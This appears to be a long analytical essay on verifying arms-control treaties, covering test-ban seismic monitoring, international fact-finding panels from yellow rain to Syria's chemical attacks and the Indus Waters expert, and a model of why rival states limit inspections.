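According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Khrushchev thought American officials had already privately accepted three, but President Kennedy denied that they had. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work. Moscow saw them as an opportunity for spying.

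According to the article, neither number came from seismology, and each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to 10, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better, but better instruments could still improve the chances by more than the four extra inspections the two governments were arguing about.

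The United States and the Soviet Union never resolved their disagreement. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them without visiting. It did not ban underground tests, which the Soviet Union continued until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its monitoring network is designed to have 337 facilities, most of which are working. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to it as a model of continuous remote monitoring backed by inspections.

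| Type of facility | Planned number | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic stations | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases |
| Laboratories | 16 | Samples from the radionuclide stations |

A seismic signal is much easier to trace than a gas because it travels at a known speed. An explosion sends out a fast wave that travels at about 8 kilometres a second through deep rock and a slower one that travels at about 4.5. The delay between their arrivals grows by one second for roughly every 10 kilometres, so a delay of 70 seconds puts the source about 700 kilometres away. Several stations together can locate the source.

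Analysts then try to determine whether the tremor was an explosion. A tremor 50 kilometres down must be natural, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes two masses of rock slide past each other, so they produce different mixes of seismic waves. But a mine blast produces waves much like those of a small nuclear test. The best proof of a nuclear explosion is radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep up through cracks and drift to a monitoring station.

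North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of under a kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), and stations around the world recorded it. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks later. After the 2013 test, xenon was detected only after about 55 days, in Japan, and for some of the other tests the network found no clear trace of it. Even so, the seismic waves and North Korea's own announcements left little doubt about any of the six tests.

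The organisation in Vienna that runs the network sends governments data and analysis, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

If the test-ban treaty were in force, a party that remained suspicious could request an on-site inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote in favour, so 22 members could block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The rule for chemical weapons is the reverse, with a challenge inspection going ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The test-ban council would have four days to decide, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request, because aftershocks die away and radioactive xenon decays.

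No one has been able to use this procedure, because the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The network therefore operates provisionally, without the inspections that should back it up.

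### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had hidden its work by "decoupling", which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. China denied the accusation. The accusation suited the US government, since President Trump had said in October 2025 that it would resume testing on an equal basis with other countries.

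Robert Floyd, the head of the Vienna organisation, first replied that the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. American officials then pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a seismic station in eastern Kazakhstan, some 700 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. They said it was neither an earthquake nor a mine blast. Floyd's organisation confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. It added that they were far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, which the network can reliably detect, and that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause.

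The size of the tremor fits either an innocent blast or the test that the United States described. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y), where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes, which is an ordinary quarry blast. But setting off an explosion in a large enough cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a blast of about 350 tonnes could produce the same tremor. Both yields are approximate because the formula comes from much bigger explosions.

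The network could therefore establish roughly where and when a small seismic event had occurred, but not whether China had tested a bomb. Inspectors could probably have learned more in the summer of 2020 by looking for aftershocks and short-lived gases. Those traces are gone, but drilling might still reach radioactive rock. China would have to agree to the drilling, because neither country has ratified the treaty that would let a council approve an inspection.

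## Expert panels that establish the facts in a dispute

An expert panel is a group of specialists asked to establish the facts in a dispute between states. Governments can use one when measurements leave a question open. In June 2020, for example, seismic stations recorded two small events, but the recordings could not show whether a Chinese bomb had caused them. The results of expert panels have ranged from a ruling that changed a dam's design to a week of talks that produced little agreement except on procedure.

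### ENMOD's committee of experts

ENMOD bans hostile environmental modification above a threshold of damage and provides for a Consultative Committee of Experts to look into suspected breaches. Under the text adopted by the United Nations, any party can request the committee from the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, who must convene it within a month. The request doesn't need to pass a vote, so no great power can block it.

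Every party may appoint one expert, including the accuser and the accused, and the Secretary-General or his representative chairs the panel. The experts may vote on procedure if they cannot agree, but not on substance. They then send the depositary a summary of their findings of fact, which must include all the views and information they received. The depositary sends the summary to all the parties and has no duty to publish it.

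Suppose the committee examined a flood that followed cloud seeding in a neighbouring state. One meteorologist might put the chance that the seeding caused the flood at 80 per cent, while the accused state's meteorologist might put it at 5 per cent. The summary would have to include both figures. This rule has some merit, because it prevents a group of friendly governments from outvoting an expert who is right. But anyone who wanted to know what caused the flood would still have to decide which expert to believe.

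Each expert may ask, through the chair, for information and help from states and international organisations. The experts have no right to enter a country or take samples, and no deadline for finishing.

A party that suspects a breach can also complain to the UN Security Council, with or without a committee report, and should include all the evidence it has. The parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But starting one takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, including France, which never joined the treaty. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes of this kind, but members rarely do.

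Murphy and Obregón Gieseken point out that a party can request the committee without waiting for a review conference. Ukraine, for example, could have had experts meeting within about a month of the Kakhovka dam's destruction. It may have seen little use in a summary that would have to include the Russian expert's account. No party has ever requested the committee, so the evidence on how panels perform comes from other panels.

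### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using fungal toxins against Hmong villages in Laos and against Khmer Rouge soldiers and villages in Cambodia. Refugees described a yellowish substance that fell like rain. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly had already asked for an investigation of alleged chemical attacks, and the Secretary-General had appointed a group of experts to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan.

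The experts never reached the places where the attacks had supposedly happened. They interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan, took blood and urine samples, and accepted samples that other people had collected. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), a cable reproducing their conclusions, shows how little use they could make of this material.

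- Two Hmong refugees said the yellow powder had fallen on them only two weeks earlier. Doctors found that their skin condition was a fungal infection at least three months old, and their blood contained no trace of the toxins.
- Thai officials invited the group to two villages where a yellow substance had appeared in February 1982. The invitation came in October, too late to be of use.
- The experts had no particular reason to doubt where the samples from Laos came from, but could not confirm "beyond a reasonable doubt" that those areas had been attacked.

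The group concluded that it could not call the allegations proven, but that it also "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" that someone might have used a toxic chemical in some instances.

This did not satisfy those who wanted a verdict. *Moscow's Poison War*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the group's pace lethargic. It also objected to the chairman, General Esmat Ezz of Egypt, because he had been prominent in his country's chemical weapons programme when Egypt worked closely with Soviet military advisers.

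In January 1982, a British defence laboratory found that a sample of yellow rain was mostly pollen. Britain told the United States, which made the discovery public only on 29 November, when the UN group had almost finished its work. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had deliberately added the pollen to keep the toxins in the victims' lungs. The UN group's conclusions do not mention pollen.

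*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) explains the yellow spots more simply as the droppings of wild honeybees. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples, all consisting mainly of pollen. A pollen specialist found that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen types, even on a single leaf, which would be strange for a factory product. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched a swarm in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Refugees who said they had seen chemical attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison.

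Meselson was not a neutral reviewer, because he had led the criticism of the American case, but the pollen results do not depend on him. The United States had still not withdrawn its charge when Tucker reviewed the controversy. Katz and Singer later reexamined a large body of declassified evidence in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* to see how far anyone could assign responsibility.

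The UN group was right to be cautious, but it left the dispute open. A few fresh samples collected on the spot and a bee specialist would probably have done more to settle it than another round of interviews.

The General Assembly responded by trying to make the next investigation faster. According to the United Nations' *Administrative and financial implications of the draft resolution contained in document A/C.1/37/L.54* (1982), a November 1982 draft resolution asked the Secretary-General to devise procedures for timely and efficient investigation. These procedures became the Secretary-General's Mechanism, under which he can send experts to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks when a UN member asks. Its best-known investigation was the later one at Ghouta.

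### An American aircraft and a Cuban crop pest

On 21 October 1996 an American anti-drugs aircraft crossed Cuba on an authorised flight to Colombia. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that destroys vegetable crops, in Matanzas province. Cuba accused the United States of releasing the insects from the aircraft. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and had released smoke to show his position.

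In June 1997 Cuba asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. The article commits the parties only to consult and cooperate. They worked out the procedure for meetings at their review conferences between 1980 and 1991, as the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders recounts in *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022). Any party can demand a meeting, which must open within 60 days. Delegations of diplomats attend and may bring experts or ask for outside help.

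The meeting took place in Geneva in August 1997. *Cuba BW allegations*, a news report from that year, states that 75 parties attended and that a British ambassador, Ian Soutar, chaired the meeting because Britain is a depositary of the treaty. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its claim. The United States opposed this, saying it had already supplied the facts, and Cuba did not press the request.

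According to a news text kept by FAS, Soutar told reporters afterwards that the flight and the infestation had both become clear, but that the meeting had found no causal link between them. The infestation had an obvious innocent explanation. An entomologist told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the insect was widespread in the Caribbean and often travelled in plant material or even on hurricanes. The timing is also weak evidence of a link, because if American aircraft crossed Cuba just once every two months, any new pest would turn up within two months of a flight.

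The BWC *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some parties thought matters remained unresolved, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. The parties agreed that governments could submit technical observations by late September, and twelve did. In December Soutar wrote to all parties that no definitive conclusion was possible, partly because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

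Neither government asked for the obvious tests. The Trench notes that nobody compared the insects genetically with others in the region, and that Cuba did not challenge the United States to prove that the aircraft's equipment could not spread insects or their eggs. Zanders still thinks the meeting managed the conflict well, because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree and dropped the matter. That was a benefit, but it depended on Cuba's willingness to stop pursuing the dispute.

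### Russia's questions about Ukrainian laboratories

The second such meeting came 25 years later. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia escalated a decade-old campaign of claims about American-funded biological work there. According to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Russia used documents supposedly recovered from captured laboratories. In June it requested a meeting to consider whether the United States and Ukraine were meeting their obligations under the convention. One of its papers, *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (Russian Federation, 2022), started from a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry.

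According to The Trench, many of the supposedly secret documents had been public for years, some on the website of the US embassy in Ukraine. The convention also permits and encourages helping other countries with disease research.

Eighty-nine parties took part in the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, according to its *Final report* (2022). They met in private and kept no summary records, although any state could ask to have its papers published. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's presentation on 5 and 6 September, and 42 parties then made statements. The meeting sent no one to the laboratories and ended without consensus on the outcome. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* reported that eight states gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many rejected the allegations.

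Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI. Its letter of 24 October included a draft resolution to set up a commission that would report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). All 15 members of the Council would have sat on the commission, so the accuser and one of the accused would both have been investigators.

The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022) records that only Russia and China voted for the draft on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

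Members that abstained mostly objected that Russia had not produced enough evidence to justify an investigation. Mexico also thought 28 days was unrealistic. Norway called it "deeply problematic" that the complaining state had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. The United Arab Emirates noted that the Council had never applied Article VI and wanted broad agreement first on what should trigger it.

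After the private meeting in Geneva, the American delegate told the Council that her country and Ukraine had debunked every allegation "point by point". China's delegate said that some of Russia's questions had gone unanswered. Outsiders can read the papers that states chose to publish, but they cannot check either account without records of the meeting. Russia's case was very weak, and most governments said so, but the procedure produced no finding that anyone could cite against it.

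### Sarin in Ghouta

The UN mission to Syria in 2013 had a better start, largely by accident. The Secretary-General set it up in March after Syria asked him to investigate an alleged attack near Aleppo, but the UN and Syria then argued for months about where the team could go. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, three days before rockets filled with sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta.

The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the team, with experts from the World Health Organization and the OPCW. They began fieldwork within five days of the attack, during short ceasefires, although a sniper fired on their convoy. They examined rockets, took soil samples, interviewed survivors and tested their blood. In September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin into three areas, according to UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical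 weapons use in Syria* (2013). The United Nations (2013) sent the full report to the Security Council and the General Assembly at the same time.

The mission's mandate was to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. But its published report gave compass bearings for some of the rockets. Outside analysts traced these bearings back from the craters on a map and announced that the lines met at a Syrian army base. Other analysts later calculated that the main type of rocket could not have flown that far. The army might still have fired from somewhere closer, but readers had turned two measurements into an attribution that the inspectors had not made or tested.

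The United Nations team was much less certain about other places. In its final report in December, it said it could not corroborate the alleged attacks in Bahhariyeh and Sheik Maqsood, according to ASIL's summary. It did not investigate a further group of allegations because it had not received enough credible information about them. These admissions probably made the Ghouta finding more credible, because they showed that the team did not confirm every claim it received.

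### Naming the attackers in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. After an OPCW fact-finding mission established that a chemical attack had taken place, the mechanism would identify the individuals, groups or governments responsible "to the greatest extent feasible", according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

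In 2016 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the armed group ISIL for one mustard gas attack. In October 2017 it blamed ISIL for a mustard gas attack at Umm Hawsh and the Syrian government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Its head, Edmond Mulet, explained the 2017 findings to the Security Council in a briefing summarised by the United Nations.

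The investigators judged both places too dangerous to visit, VOC FM reported. For Khan Shaykhun they relied on samples collected by others, witness interviews, video and flight data. They also had unusually good physical evidence, because laboratories still held samples of a sarin ingredient from the declared stocks that Syria had handed over in 2014. Impurities in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun matched those stocks. The stocks Syria had declared and given up therefore served as a reference for tracing later attacks.

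Mulet claimed "sufficient evidence of a credible and reliable nature", which is a modest standard. Russia argued that no one should draw such a conclusion without visiting Khan Shaykhun, and that the investigators who visited the airbase where the aircraft had allegedly taken off had failed to take samples. These were fair questions about method, but the investigators could hardly have made the town safe to visit, and the match of impurities did not depend on anyone going there.

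The mechanism's mandate was due to expire on 17 November. According to Security Council Report's *January 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018), the United States proposed an extension on 24 October, two days before the report came out, to keep the renewal separate from the findings. Russia wanted to see the report first. It failed to get the meeting postponed and then vetoed the draft, which had 11 votes in favour, according to the United Nations. On 16 November it vetoed another American draft, its tenth veto in support of Syria during the war, according to the BBC's *Syria*.

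 The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of undermining the UN's ability to deter further attacks, the BBC reported.

A rival text that Russia preferred won only four votes. Japan then proposed a short extension so that members could discuss changes to the mechanism's methods, according to the United Nations (2017). Russia vetoed the extension too, and the mandate ran out. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* notes that Russia had supported creating the mechanism but rejected its legitimacy after the panel blamed the Syrian government.

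The states that wanted attribution to continue moved it to a body where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria. The OPCW's director-general set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which Syria refused to let in. The team reports on whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular party carried out an attack.

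In its first four reports, published between 2020 and 2024, the team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, and ISIL for one in Marea. Russia and Syria rejected the findings about the air force. They argued that the convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame and that only the Security Council can do so. Their legal argument has some basis, because the convention does not mention such a team. But the convention does tell the conference of the parties to oversee compliance, and more than the required two-thirds of the states voting thought this was enough.

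### A ruling that binds

Unlike any of these bodies, the neutral expert under the Indus Waters Treaty can issue rulings that the states concerned must obey. India and Pakistan signed the treaty in 1960, with help from the World Bank, to divide the rivers they share. It allows India to build hydroelectric dams on the rivers assigned to Pakistan, but sets limits on such things as how much water a dam can hold back.

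If the two governments cannot settle a technical disagreement, either can ask for a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer. The governments choose the engineer together, or the World Bank does if they cannot agree. The expert's decision is final and binding on matters within the expert's competence. Broader legal disputes go to a court of arbitration.

Pakistan used this procedure in 2005 to challenge India's Baglihar dam. The expert, the Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, visited the site, heard both sides and issued his ruling in February 2007. He accepted India's gated spillway, which Pakistan had opposed, but told India to lower the dam's height, reduce its usable storage and raise its water intakes. India completed the dam in line with his ruling.

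In the next case, which went badly, India and Pakistan disagreed about the Kishenganga and Ratle projects and about which forum should hear the dispute. India wanted a neutral expert and Pakistan wanted a court, so in 2022 the World Bank appointed both. In January 2025 the expert, the French engineer Michel Lino, decided that he was competent to rule on the design questions, and India welcomed his decision.

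In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The court of arbitration found in June that the treaty does not allow one side to suspend it, and India rejected the court's authority. India also asked Lino to stop his proceedings, but he continued and held further sessions in Vienna in November 2025 without India.

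The treaty's wording on neutral experts was the same in 2007 and 2025, so the binding force of a ruling cannot explain why India responded differently. In 2007 India wanted the treaty to continue and could satisfy the ruling by changing some engineering drawings. By 2025 it was using the treaty to put pressure on Pakistan over an unrelated matter.

### Six choices in the design of a panel

A panel's designers must decide who can start it, who appoints its members, what evidence they can see, how sure they must be, whether they may name a culprit, and who can read the result. In the table, a finding is usable if it is clear enough for a government to act on without repeating the investigation.

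| Case | Trigger | Appointment | Access | Standard of proof | Power to attribute | Publication | Usable finding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENMOD committee | Any party | One expert per party | No right of entry | None stated | Facts only, no vote | Sent to the parties | Never used |
| Yellow rain, 1981–82 | General Assembly vote | Secretary-General | Refugees, but no attack sites | No fixed standard | No | Yes | No |
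| Cuba, 1997 | Any party | Delegations of the parties | None | None stated | Not ruled out | Procedural report | No |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Any party | Delegations of the parties | None | None stated | Not ruled out | Procedural report and some papers | No |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Request by a UN member | Secretary-General | Sites, within days | Clear and convincing | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN-OPCW mechanism, 2015–17 | Security Council | Secretary-General | Samples, but not the two 2017 sites | Sufficient evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
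| OPCW team, from 2018 | Vote of the parties | OPCW director-general | Syria refused entry | Reasonable grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baglihar, 2005–07 | Either state | Both states, or the World Bank | Site and documents | Engineer's judgement | Not needed | Summary | Yes |

The success of these inquiries corresponds fairly well to how their experts were appointed. Four of the five inquiries whose specialists answered to an official or institution produced a usable finding, while neither of the two meetings to which every party sent its own delegation did. ENMOD's committee looks more like those two meetings, since governments appoint its experts, of whom there can be up to 78, and it does not vote on substance.

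Independent appointment was not enough for the yellow rain group. The Secretary-General chose its members, as he did for Ghouta, and neither group had the power to name a culprit. The main difference was that the Ghouta team collected its own samples within days. Access to good evidence seems to matter more than access to the site. The mechanism was able to work without visiting Khan Shaykhun because other people had preserved samples and a laboratory had something to compare them with.

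A standard of proof below certainty also helped. The yellow rain experts could not prove the allegations and had no agreed category for a claim that was merely likely. A "reasonable grounds" standard lets a team report something useful on incomplete evidence, but it also makes the result easier for the accused to dismiss.

The power to attribute responsibility did not determine whether a panel's findings were usable, but it made it harder for the panel to survive. The Ghouta team completed its work without that power. The mechanism used it against an ally of a permanent member of the Security Council, and depended on that member for renewal. Letting a single party start proceedings had little effect on quality, since such proceedings failed twice in Geneva and succeeded at Baglihar.

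Every usable finding was published, at least in summary, but so was the yellow rain report. According to Think Global Health, the 1997 consultation produced one report on procedure and one on substance, and only the one on procedure was published.

The comparison covers only seven cases, and three of the four successes come from one war, with the same accused government and many of the same laboratories. Chemical attacks also leave better evidence than a pest that might have arrived on its own. Treaty drafters can use the comparison to identify potential problems, but it is far too small to show which design works best.

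### The charge that panels are political

Both sides in the Cold War and its aftermath have accused panels of bias. The Heritage Foundation suspected the yellow rain group's chairman of Soviet sympathies, and Russia accused the investigators working on Syria of favoring the West. Politics does affect these panels, because governments decide which allegations to raise, which teams to fund and which mandates to end.

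Douma, where an attack in April 2018 killed dozens of people, is the most uncomfortable case for the OPCW. Its fact-finding mission reported in 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used chlorine. Leaked documents then showed that two former inspectors had dissented, one of them over whether the gas cylinders found there had fallen from the air. The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence. Its attribution team later commissioned new engineering and chemical analysis and blamed a Syrian helicopter. This work answered most of the technical objections, but the OPCW would have been in a stronger position if it had published the disagreement itself. A rule like ENMOD's, which requires a summary to include all views, would have helped.

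Still, the record does not fit a simple charge of bias very well. The mechanism and the OPCW team both blamed ISIL as well as the Syrian government. The yellow rain group declined to confirm an American accusation that later evidence mostly undermined, so its caution looks more like good judgement than Soviet influence. The hidden Ghouta-type rockets that inspectors found in 2026 are also hard to reconcile with the old government's claim to have declared everything, though they do not prove who fired the rockets in 2013.

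The alternative to a panel is usually a national assessment, which can be worse. According to Meselson and Robinson, the American investigators of yellow rain used unreliable interviews and laboratory methods, dismissed or withheld contrary evidence, and had no independent review. An international panel at least includes members who do not work for the accuser.

### What follows a finding of breach

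A finding rarely has automatic consequences. Under ENMOD, if the Security Council decides that a violation has harmed or is likely to harm a party, the other parties must provide or support assistance when that party asks for it, but the convention sets no penalty for the violator. The general law of treaties lets other parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but suspending a weapons ban would also free the violator from it.

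Arms treaties between two countries depend even more on goodwill. The START treaties sent disputes to a joint commission that could act only if both governments agreed. Wasil and colleagues recount that after Russia stopped inspections under New START, the US State Department formally reported a breach in January 2023, and the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Inspections did not resume, even though the State Department's finding was accurate.

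Force or the threat of it can achieve more than a panel's findings, sometimes before the panel has reported. Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 while the United States was threatening air strikes over the chemical attack in Ghouta. Syria deposited its accession papers on 14 September, two days before the UN published its mission's report on the attack, so the report cannot have caused the decision. It did make it harder to deny that an attack had happened.

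The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a wider range of responses. The parties can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or take a grave case to the UN. After the OPCW team's first report in 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the attacks and where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. Assad's government remained in power for more than three years afterwards.

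## Why rival states rarely accept intrusive verification

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of air strikes, but rivals of roughly equal strength cannot easily force each other to sign a treaty. Any treaty between them can therefore contain only the inspections that both will accept, which are usually few. A state may refuse inspections because it plans to cheat, but an honest state may also refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm that it is complying may see enough to help their own government defeat it.

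### The two limits on monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states rarely agree to arm less, even though doing so together could save them money and keep the same balance of power. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its militaries in 2016. Fear of secret cheating seems to be an incomplete explanation, because a state can remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

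The trouble is that a deal has to satisfy two requirements at once. Monitoring must make cheating a bad bet for the inspected state. It must also not expose that state's weaknesses so badly that the other side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, using what it has learned. Let m be the chance that monitoring catches a cheater in a given period. A deal that needs inspection is possible only if

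m_min ≤ m_max

where m_min is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and m_max is the highest level that is safe for the inspected state.

The lower limit comes from comparing the temptation to cheat with the reward for complying. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, cheating does not pay when

[p + m × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within the period, G is what success would be worth compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is the benefit the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward. The cheater loses the reward if monitoring exposes the programme or the new weapon becomes known.

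Suppose p is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. The temptation is then 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9m, so monitoring must catch at least a third of cheating. If the technology becomes quicker to build and p rises to 0.2, the temptation rises to 9 and the expected loss becomes 2 + 8m, so monitoring must catch about 88 per cent.

For the upper limit, suppose the inspecting state would give up 12 points of benefit by breaking the deal, and that the secrets its inspectors pick up are worth 20 × m points in a war or an arms race. Monitoring is then safe up to m = 0.6. The first deal works at any level between 33 and 60 per cent, but the second is impossible because 88 is more than 60. If the negotiators can redesign the inspections so that they leak half as much, even perfect monitoring becomes safe and the second deal is possible again. (The full model also lets the inspected state throw the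 inspectors out and arm openly, which lowers the upper limit.)

Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections leaked nothing, rivals could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because certain detection would leave neither worse off than having no deal. This assumes that enough cooperation can make detection certain. That is reasonable for battleships but doubtful for a vial of bacteria, which inspectors could miss even with full access to the country.

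### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

The first of three historical tests is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington took this as a sign of guilt. Most of the obstruction happened at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to examine that office because it had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

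There is good evidence that Iraq feared inspection for this reason, but weaker evidence that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had leaked nothing. The United States was already sponsoring coups against Saddam and might have wanted him gone even with proof that he had disarmed.

The second test compares different weapons in the same period. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' largest warships without inspections. These ships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could count them. The powers reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military use and only inspectors could have kept track of them.

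Britain refused inspectors, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" rather than a secret arsenal. If France learned how small Britain's stocks were, it might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany. American officials similarly feared that Japan would discover how weak their defenses in the Philippines were.

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on two pairs of Cold War negotiations. In one pair, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. They attribute the change to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos from space.

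The other pair concerns the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept them either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

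In the second round, the negotiators limited permanent monitoring to one production plant on each side. A sensor at the gate could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

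The INF pair is the most persuasive evidence for the theory because the countries and the missiles stayed the same while the inspections changed. But the Soviet leadership also changed when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. His Politburo decided that the army objected to inspectors more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. The new government may have been less worried about exposing much the same secrets.

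The arms races in all three tests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this figure does not mean that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of all arming.

### Distinguishability and integration

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes dual-use technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to see. In terms of the earlier example, low distinguishability raises m_min and high integration lowers m_max.

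The study covers 24 weapon technologies, each graded high or low on distinguishability and integration. The distinguishability grade is based on a technology's physical appearance, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from civilian to military use. The integration grade is based on how widespread and expensive the technology is. Some technologies changed over time and count more than once, which gives 29 cases.

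| | Niche use | Widespread use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles in silos since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases, including biotechnology since 1953 and cyber weapons |

Missile silos are the easiest case for verification. Civilian space rockets stand on large launch pads at well-known sites, while military missiles sit in hardened underground silos, and an inspector who visits a silo learns little about tanks or submarines. In the early 1960s, however, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. Vaynman and Volpe argue that their later separation made SALT I possible, and that better satellites were only part of the explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellite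 images help most when civilian and military sites look different.

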